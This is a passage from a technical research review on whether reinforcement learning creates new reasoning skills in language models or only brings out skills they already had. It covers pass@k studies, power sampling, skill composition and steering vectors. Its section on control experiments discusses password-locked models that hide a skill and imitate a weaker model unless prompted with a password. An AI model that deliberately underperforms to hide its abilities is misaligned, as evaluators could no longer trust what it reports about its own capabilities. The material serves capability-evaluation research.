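With c = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these are +0.64 and −0.16. Training favours sound reasoning on average as long as it leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. But if c is zero, the model produces no sound reasoning for training to favour. The theorem explains how sound solutions become more common once they occur, which the elicitation view also predicts.

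This can work slowly. After 180 steps of their own training run, the model got nearly all the easier training problems right, but a substantial share of those right answers still came from flawed reasoning. On AIME 2024, however, CoT-Pass@K rose notably within the first 20 steps, which is easier to explain if the model was already close to reasoning soundly on these problems.

### Longer training and other kinds of problems

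Researchers at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier studies may have trained too briefly, or only on mathematics that the base model knew well. They claimed in the paper's full title that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". According to Wen and colleagues, the NVIDIA team saw new reasoning patterns emerge but also acknowledged some loss on pass@k. The team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the small distilled model from Yin and colleagues' experiment. To keep the model exploring during a long run, they penalized drift from a reference copy and periodically replaced that copy.

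Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, ran the most detailed test of it. For each question, they gave the starting model and the trained model 1,024 to 16,384 attempts each and recorded whether each model found a correct answer. The questions covered mathematics, science, facts, programming and puzzles.

On some puzzles, the training clearly extended what the model could solve. The trained model stayed ahead of the starting model up to the largest number of attempts on graph colouring with 20 points, the planning task boxnet and a set of one-dimensional pattern puzzles. On another graph-colouring task, training raised accuracy with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but the starting model also solved everything within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts they scored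 30% and 40%.

Over all the questions, every trained model lost more than it gained.

| Trained model | Solved by the starting model | Of these, lost | Not solved by the starting model | Of these, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,563 | 163 | 841 | 36 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,563 | 175 | 841 | 48 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,771 | 56 | 633 | 28 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,771 | 86 | 633 | 26 |
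| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,441 | 23 | 509 | 8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,497 | 23 | 453 | 16 |

Some questions change columns by luck, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may succeed in one test and fail in the next. But testing the same model twice would produce about as many gains as losses, so luck can't explain 175 losses against 48 gains, though it could explain 23 against 16.

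ProRL's starting model had already solved 1,411 of the 1,547 mathematics questions, which also left less room for gains than for losses. Version 2 failed to solve 62 of those (4%) but solved 9 of the other 136 (7%). Of the 48 gains, 39 came from outside mathematics, which fits the ProRL team's view that training expands what a model can solve mainly where its earlier training was weak.

The AIME24 result in the same study deserves less weight. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems and version 1 of ProRL solved 83.3%. Random guessing with as many attempts would do better than both. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that checking only final answers can mislead with so many attempts.

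Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, once with DAPO and once with supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, the DAPO model did better with one attempt per problem (41% against 36%) but worse with 256 (55% against 67%). The base model reached 63% with 256 attempts, so training on the same problems could raise or lower the share solved in that many attempts, depending on the method.

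### Reweighting without training

If reinforcement learning only shifts probability towards solutions the base model already favours, a better way of sampling from the base model should give similar results. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the probability of every complete solution to the fourth power and rescaling. This makes likely solutions much more likely and the others less likely.

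Lowering the temperature also favors likely outputs, but it works one token at a time, so the result differs from raising the probabilities of complete solutions to a power. Suppose a model begins 40% of its solutions with "Let" and always continues them the same way. It begins the other 60% with "We" and splits them evenly between two continuations. The three complete solutions then have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A temperature of 1/4 raises the probability of each first word to the fourth power and rescales, so the model begins with "We" 84% of the time. If the probabilities of complete solutions are raised to the fourth power and rescaled instead, the model begins with "Let" 61% of the time, because the single most likely solution begins with "Let".

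Nobody can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate this distribution with a method called Metropolis–Hastings:

1. The model writes the next block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it.
3. It compares the probabilities of the two versions under the base model. It tends to keep the more likely one but sometimes accepts the other.
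4. After ten rewrites, it moves on to the next block.

The method uses no reference answers and no training, but a solution of average length takes about nine times as many tokens to generate as usual. It returns a single solution, so one lucky answer among hundreds can't raise its score, as it can with pass@k. Karan and Du compared the method with GRPO on MATH-500.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
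|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 49.8 | 40.0 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 62.8 | 47.8 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 70.6 | 50.8 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 74.0 | 40.6 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling achieved 86% to 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning, while low temperature alone achieved 67% and 54%. On programming problems, power sampling beat GRPO for all three models, but the GRPO models had been trained only on mathematics. The margin was largest for Phi, in large part because GRPO lowered its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

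This is stronger evidence than a high pass@k that the skill was reachable by sampling. A high pass@k means correct solutions are somewhere among hundreds of samples, and someone with the answer key has to find them. Here the base model's own probabilities were enough to pick them out. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster. It matched or beat Karan and Du's method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

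Power sampling helped much less on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base on the 120 AIME problems from their first-word experiment. It scored 10.0% on the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly below greedy decoding. On the 30 problems from 2025 it scored 13.8%, against 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for greedy decoding. Reinforcement learning had brought the model to 19.3% over the whole set. Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of solutions that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%, probably because repeated text is very easy to predict. A likely solution is often a right one on MATH-500, where the base model already does fairly well, but that link seems to be much weaker on AIME problems.

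### Combining known steps

The studies so far mostly test whether the base model ever produces a right solution. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, instead tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine steps it already knows. They invented functions that transform strings of letters, so that no model could have seen the problems before. For example, if one function reverses a string and another doubles each letter, applying both in turn to "cat" gives "tac" and then "ttaacc".

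The researchers first taught a model individual functions by ordinary next-token training, then applied reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only single functions, the model became very good at those but failed to combine them. When they rewarded combinations of two functions, it learned to handle unseen pairs and longer chains. The ability also carried over to a different task for which the model had learned only the single steps. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

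Yuan and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly applied pass@k to tasks the base model already handles well, where it is bound to catch up as the number of attempts grows. A note posted with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* reports that the gap between trained and untrained models shrinks on easy problems but widens dramatically on difficult ones. The component skills were present before reinforcement learning, but repeated sampling didn't find the right combination for the harder chains. Whether such a skill counts as new depends on which sense of "latent" is meant.

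The failure of training on single functions is an important control, because a model can improve on combined problems just by getting better at each part. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, trained models on these pairs, and tested them on chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.7%, compared with 46.4% after training on separate problems. Models with 4, 14 and 30 billion parameters improved by 10 to 29 points. But if a chain succeeds only when all three parts do, raising accuracy on each part from 77% to 90% would be enough to produce the 8-billion-parameter model's gain. The models may therefore have become better at combining problems, or just more reliable on each one. In the string experiment, by contrast, the model was already good at each function and still failed on combinations.

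Results on other tasks are mixed. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 make 36 as (5 + 7) × 3. The paper represents each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and trees of shapes they hadn't seen. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on some of the deep, lopsided ones.

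*OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of separate mathematical skills, then tested them on problems that needed both. Accuracy on the single skills often exceeded 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed when they had to integrate the two. In the string experiment, too, training on single functions wasn't enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that training on combined tasks also improved the single skills, while training on single skills helped less with combined tasks.

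*Select and Improve* (2026) challenges Yuan and colleagues more directly, using chains of algebra problems over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped substantially if the model had first seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples it did not help, although the model could solve the individual parts. *Select and Improve* describes this result as in tension with the string experiment, where knowing the single functions was enough.

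The two results may differ in how often the model managed a combination before training began. For the eight-step problem from the start of this section, only about 0.1% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a correct solution, so training on that problem directly would not work. The model solves a two-step problem of the same kind in 9% of rollouts, and 78% of groups would contain a correct solution. If training on short problems makes the model choose well at each step, it can then solve longer problems often enough for training to continue on those. The base model's samples limit what the first round of training can reinforce, but later rounds start from a model that has already improved.

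## Does the success of small vectors show that the skills were already there?

Steering vectors seem to offer a quicker way to settle the question than drawing thousands of samples per problem. If adding the same few numbers at every token makes a model solve problems it used to fail, it is natural to conclude that the model could have solved them all along. Sinii and colleagues drew that conclusion in May 2025. Their argument has four steps:

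1. Trained steering vectors recover most of the accuracy gained by reinforcement learning on all the weights.
2. A steering vector can only amplify features the network already has and cannot create new ones.
3. The skill that the vectors recover was therefore already in the base model.
4. Full reinforcement learning therefore also mostly brings out existing skill.

The scores support the claim about recovery fairly well, although part of the gain comes from answer format and steadier sampling. The claim about amplification has much less support. Sinii and colleagues call it a working assumption and support it only by noting that researchers usually interpret contrastive vectors this way. The last step also depends on the unstated assumption that full fine-tuning raises accuracy in the same way as the vectors do.

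Sinii and colleagues still stated this conclusion in their ICML 2025 abstract. In the EMNLP abstract, they instead claim an upper bound on parameters, which follows from the scores alone, without assuming anything about what a vector can do.

The May paper also makes a conditional version of the claim, that steering is usually enough when the base model "knows" how to solve the task. To test this, researchers would have to use something other than the vectors to find out what the model knows. Otherwise the only evidence of that knowledge would be the vectors' success, which the knowledge is supposed to explain.

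### Whether a constant can create something new

At the last layer, the assumption about amplification is nearly exact. Apart from normalization, a vector there changes the difference between two tokens' logits by the same amount in every context, so it can't teach the model to tell two contexts apart. In earlier layers the vector passes through nonlinear units, and a constant can then change which function the network computes. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and a small network computes

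h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + b)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

With b = −2, h₂ is zero for every input and the network adds x₁ and x₂. With b = −1, h₂ becomes 1 when both inputs are 1, and the output is 1 only if exactly one of the inputs is 1. Changing one bias turns addition into a logical test. The weights that the test needs were already there, but nobody could have seen the test in the network's behaviour because h₂ was never active.

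Cai and colleagues found that trained vectors depend on this kind of processing. Their vectors worked well in the lower and middle layers but got worse near the output, even though the gradients there were about as large. Letting the vector's strength vary by token improved results in the late layers, but a control with the same number of parameters and a constant strength did not. If the vectors only amplified features directly, it would be odd for them to do worst in the layers with the least processing after them.

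The general result on trained biases goes much further. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, studied a network with one hidden layer:

y = Σ_i A_i φ(B_i x + b_i)

Here x is the input, A_i and B_i are the weights out of and into hidden unit i, and φ is a function such as max(0, z). They drew all the weights at random, froze them and trained only the biases b_i. They proved that such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs. For any error and any chance of failure above zero, some number of hidden units is enough. The proof works as follows:

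1. By an older theorem, some ordinary network with suitable weights approximates the function.
2. If a random network has enough units, it will very probably contain a near copy of every unit in that ordinary network.
3. Suitable biases keep those copies active and switch off every other unit, by making its input negative for all x in the set.

This needs an enormous number of units. If each unit to be copied has ten weights, and a random unit matches when each weight falls within the right 1% of its range, only one random unit in 10²⁰ would match. An MLP in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 units. Williams and colleagues describe the theorem as a statement of existence and report that practical networks need far fewer units than the proof requires.

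In one experiment, they gave a network with 32,000 hidden units a single set of random weights and trained a separate set of biases for each of seven image-classification tasks. The tasks included recognizing handwritten digits, items of clothing and characters from several scripts. The results were similar to those of a fully trained network of the same size, with about 25 million parameters, on every task except one set of Japanese characters. Random weights contain no knowledge of handwriting, so the biases must have supplied whatever was specific to each task.

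In a similar experiment, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020, *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*) trained only the BatchNorm parameters of deep image classifiers and left all the others at random values. BatchNorm normalizes each feature, then multiplies it by one trained number and adds another. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a 110-layer network reached 69.5% accuracy with 8,300 trained parameters, compared with 93.3% when all 1.7 million were trained and 10% for guessing. An 866-layer network trained the same way reached 82%. Training an equal number of randomly chosen parameters elsewhere reached only 56%, so the location of the trained parameters matters as well as their number.

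The claim that trained constants can only amplify existing features is therefore not literally true of neural networks in general. But neither result carries over directly to steering vectors. Frankle and colleagues also trained the multipliers, which steering vectors lack. Williams and colleagues gave every hidden unit its own bias. A steering vector for Llama has only 4,096 numbers, which shift the inputs of 14,336 MLP units through a frozen matrix, so it can't switch off an arbitrary set of units.

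The frozen weights also limit what biases can do in a network of fixed size. Williams and colleagues trained only the biases of recurrent networks, which feed their state back into themselves, to produce a repeating wave. When the random weights were too small, the networks produced the first peak and then went flat. Networks whose weights were also trained did not have this problem.

A defender of the elicitation view can add that the biases in the proof only select a useful part of the network that was there by chance and turn off the rest. Williams and colleagues tested this by training both biases and masks, which can only switch units on or off, on the same random weights. On handwritten digits, the masks reached 91.9% accuracy and the biases 93.4%, so selection alone does nearly as well. Frankle and colleagues likewise found that training had disabled between a quarter and half of the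 random features.

This reply makes the assumption true by definition, because it counts anything that some choice of constants could produce as a "feature". The assumption then gives no information about what the model learned in pretraining. By the same standard, a wide enough random network already has every skill that a continuous function can describe, because it contains a subnetwork for each such function. If "feature" instead means something the network computes and uses before training, a constant can create new features.

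Both sides agree that reasoning depends on pretraining. Nobody would expect steering vectors to make a Llama model with random weights solve word problems. The two sides disagree only about whether reinforcement learning adds a skill afterward, so it is more useful to ask how much the vectors could add.

### How much the vectors could store

The original weights stay frozen, so the vectors contain everything that training adds to the model. The table compares their size with the model's and with the other limits from the earlier discussion of parameter counts. The last column shows how much plain English text would fill the same space, at six bytes per word.

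| | Size | As plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of Llama-3.1-8B, 16 bits each | 16 gigabytes | 2.7 billion words |
| 131,072 steering parameters, 16 bits each | 262 kilobytes | 44,000 words |
| Most that 300 steps of right-or-wrong rewards can supply | 77 kilobytes | 13,000 words |
| The same steering parameters at 2 bits each | 33 kilobytes | 5,500 words |
| 13 parameters, 16 bits each | 26 bytes | 4 words |

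The argument that the skills were already there is strong when training changes only 13 parameters. These take up 26 bytes, just enough for the phrase "multiply before you divide". No one could explain how to solve word problems in that space to a reader who didn't already know arithmetic and English, so nearly all of the method must come from the frozen weights.

The argument is weaker for a full set of steering vectors. A short textbook would fit into 262 kilobytes, and even 33 kilobytes could hold many formulas and methods. The vectors probably use much less of this capacity, because the same numbers apply to every token of every problem. Researchers could measure how much they use by rounding the entries more and more coarsely until accuracy falls. If the vectors still worked with a few hundred bits in total, the argument would be nearly as strong as it is with 13 parameters.

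Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this kind of argument into a definition. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the view that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training only brings it to the surface. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score, C(T_δ). If the program can also use a model's weights θ, they write C(T_δ | θ). The information the model contains about the task is the difference:

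I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

On this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. Steering vectors and the few lines of code that add them are such a program. With Llama-3.1-8B, they take up about 262 kilobytes and reach 70% on GSM8K, so the shortest program that reaches 70% is at most about that long.

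Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured program lengths for mathematics, translation and instruction following with three models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. On some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. But with models that had only been pretrained, the best scores typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After the developers trained the models further, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. This further training seems to have added a good deal of useful information to the weights, although a better search might find shorter programs for the pretrained models too.

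A short program doesn't prove that the skill was already there, for two reasons. First, Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the work of finding it, and a short program can be hard to find, just as a safe's short combination can be. Second, a new skill may need few bits if it builds on old ones. In the string experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the model knew the single functions but failed to apply them in sequence. An instruction such as "apply the inner function first, then the outer one" takes about 50 bytes, yet it describes the ability the model lacked. A short description therefore shows that a small change could produce the skill, but not whether sampling would ever have found it.

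The number of solutions also matters. If one setting in a thousand would work, choosing a working one takes only about 10 bits, however many numbers the setting contains. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors for a science benchmark, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The first set scored 67.5% and the eighth 62.0%. This suggests that many different shifts bring out much the same behaviour, as we would expect if they trigger something the network can already do. Orthogonality is a weak constraint here, though, because seven earlier vectors leave more than 99% of the dimensions free, and the T-Tech group found that additional orthogonal vectors at a single layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse.

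Another way to measure what training adds is to record how fast the model improves. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, consider a model that learns from n labelled examples. Before each update, they record the loss ℓ, the number of bits the current model would need to encode the next label. They then subtract what the finished model would need for n new examples:

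EDL = Σ_i ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n · L_test(θ*)

Suppose a model needs 4 bits for the first of 1,000 labels and 1 bit for each of the others, and its final test loss is 1 bit. Its excess description length (EDL) is 3 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily from 4 bits to 1 over the 1,000 examples, the EDL is about 1,500 bits. Both models reach the same test loss, but the second had to learn much more from the data. If the labels are random, the EDL is close to zero because there is no general pattern to learn.

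*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several model families and reports that bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes takes only a single example. Its controlled experiments indicate that the model's prior knowledge causes the difference. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands can recover 95%. A set of steering vectors has more parameters than that, so its success on mathematics is consistent with bringing out existing skills.

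EDL assumes labelled examples, so researchers would have to adapt it to use it with a reward. They would also have to separate skill from format. Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that learning a format causes a brief early effect, distinct from learning the task.

### From the vectors to full fine-tuning

Even if the vectors only bring out existing skill, full fine-tuning may not do the same, because two training methods can reach the same score in different ways. Sinii and colleagues concluded that single vectors at different layers reach similar accuracy through different learned mechanisms. Full fine-tuning changes billions of weights, so its effect could differ from that of a constant vector much more than the effects of two constant vectors differ from each other.

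A simple check would be to compare which problems the two trained models solve. If each solves 43 out of 100 and their successes are unrelated, both will solve about 18 of the same problems. If the two methods bring out the same skill, the overlap should be much larger, even after allowing for some problems being easier.

The best reply for the elicitation view comes from experiments that copy a trained model instead of only matching its score. With one vector per layer, Cai and colleagues recovered more than 85% of a reinforcement-trained teacher's gain on most tasks in mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. The vectors pointed in broadly similar directions whether the teacher was trained by updating all its weights or with LoRA. Adding a constant vector at each layer therefore reproduces much of the effect of full reinforcement learning on these models.

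*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar evidence from π0.5, a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. The experiment measured how reinforcement learning had shifted the model's activations, then added this shift at four strengths to the model without that training. With the best strength for each of three groups of tasks, the shift recovered 50%, 60% and 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Choosing the best strength somewhat inflates these figures. At its original strength, the shift recovered only about 15% of the gain on the first group.

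The vectors in these experiments recover less than the full gain, and the part they miss could include a new skill. Suppose full fine-tuning raises accuracy by 20 points, 19 of them on problems the base model sometimes solves and one on problems it never solves. Vectors could recover 95% of the gain without recovering any of the new skill. To check for this, researchers could group the problems by how often the base model solves them and calculate a recovery fraction for each group, rather than one for all problems. With 13 parameters, the recovered share did vary widely between benchmarks.

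A defender of the elicitation view can reply that much of the gap between vectors and full training comes from how the vectors were trained rather than from their form. Meral and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Vectors trained to imitate the reinforcement-trained models had fallen a little short, but new vectors trained directly on the reward exceeded the gains of two fully trained models, one for rendering text and one for matching human preferences. In a user study, people liked the new vectors' images about as much as those of the trained models. For language models, too, vectors sometimes matched or beat full fine-tuning, and in those cases there is no gap to explain. But vectors that match full fine-tuning on average may still do better on some problems and worse on others.

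The scale of the experiments is a more serious limit. The T-Tech group's models have at most 14 billion parameters, and its single-vector runs took roughly 300 steps, compared with more than 8,000 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Leading developers in 2026 apply reinforcement learning to much larger models and to long tasks in programming and tool use. If new skill builds up gradually, with each round of training making harder problems solvable, we would not expect to see much of it after 300 steps on problems the model can often solve already.

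Longer training could also supply more information than the vectors can hold. At T-Tech's batch size, 8,000 steps would produce about 16 million rollouts. Those rollouts could supply up to 16 million bits, nearly eight times the capacity of Llama's steering vectors at 16 bits per number. The true amount would be lower, but the gap between vectors and full fine-tuning could still widen.

Vectors may work better in larger models, since Morris and colleagues needed to train fewer parameters for larger Qwen models. A model with more pretraining may also have more skill to bring out. These points ease the concern about model size more than the concern about training length, because none of these experiments trained vectors for thousands of steps on problems far beyond the base model's ability.

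### Control experiments

A steering vector's success is useful evidence that a model already had a skill only if the vector would probably fail in a model that lacked it. Suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack the skill, and vectors succeed in 90% of models that have it. If they also succeed in 30% of models that lack it, a success raises our confidence that the model had the skill from 50% to 75%. If they succeed in only 5% of those models, it raises our confidence to about 95%. Nobody has measured these rates for trained steering vectors, but researchers could do so using two kinds of model.

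| Model | If vectors can only bring out skill | If vectors can also create skill |
|---|---|---|
| Has the skill, but hides it | Vectors succeed | Vectors succeed |
| Lacks the skill, but full fine-tuning can teach it | Vectors fail | Vectors may succeed |

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models of the first kind, trained to use a skill only when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. These models certainly have the skill, so vectors trained without the password should recover it if they are a good test of whether a skill was already there.

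*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of bringing out such hidden skills. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best, giving examples or starting the answer for the model worked fairly well, and activation steering wasn't effective. A failure to steer a model is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a skill. Vectors trained on a reward might do better, since how a vector is found can make a large difference even when its form is the same.

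A model that lacks the skill is harder to obtain, because it must still succeed often enough to learn the task through full fine-tuning. One could pretrain two copies of a small model, omitting one topic from the second copy's training text, and then teach that topic to both copies with vectors and, separately, with full fine-tuning. If the vectors worked equally well on both copies, their success would be weak evidence of prior knowledge.

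In the closest experiment so far, Cai and colleagues trained the same model to imitate different teachers. Vectors transferred the abilities of teachers trained by reinforcement learning, but did much worse with the other teachers, and training sometimes collapsed. Vectors, LoRA and full fine-tuning did about equally well when the teacher's text was close to what the model being trained would write, but full fine-tuning did best and vectors worst when the text was far from that.

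This is good evidence that vectors don't succeed at everything, and that reinforcement learning makes a kind of change that suits them. It is weaker evidence that the skills were already there, because a teacher can write very differently from the learning model without knowing anything more. Cai and colleagues attribute the failures to corrections that vary too much from token to token for a constant vector to supply. Adding a teacher with the same skills as the model but an unfamiliar style would show whether the vectors fail because of missing skills or because of style. Two of the five models had already learned to write long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 before the experiment, so they had much of what reinforcement learning might otherwise have had to teach.

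Meral and colleagues ran a similar comparison on image models. They used DreamBooth, a form of supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model what a particular subject, such as someone's dog, looks like from a few pictures. LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered detectably more of the change from DreamBooth than constant vectors did, but not detectably more of the change from reinforcement learning. The model couldn't have learned what that dog looks like before this training, so the vectors did worse than LoRA when training had to add something new.

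The string functions would allow the same test for reasoning. Researchers could train steering vectors with the same reward on the pairs of functions from which the fully trained model learned to handle longer chains. If the vectors failed, this would be a skill that reinforcement learning can build but a constant shift can't bring out, and conclusions about vectors couldn't be extended to full fine-tuning. If they succeeded, a few thousand constants would be enough to make a model combine functions it had only used one at a time.
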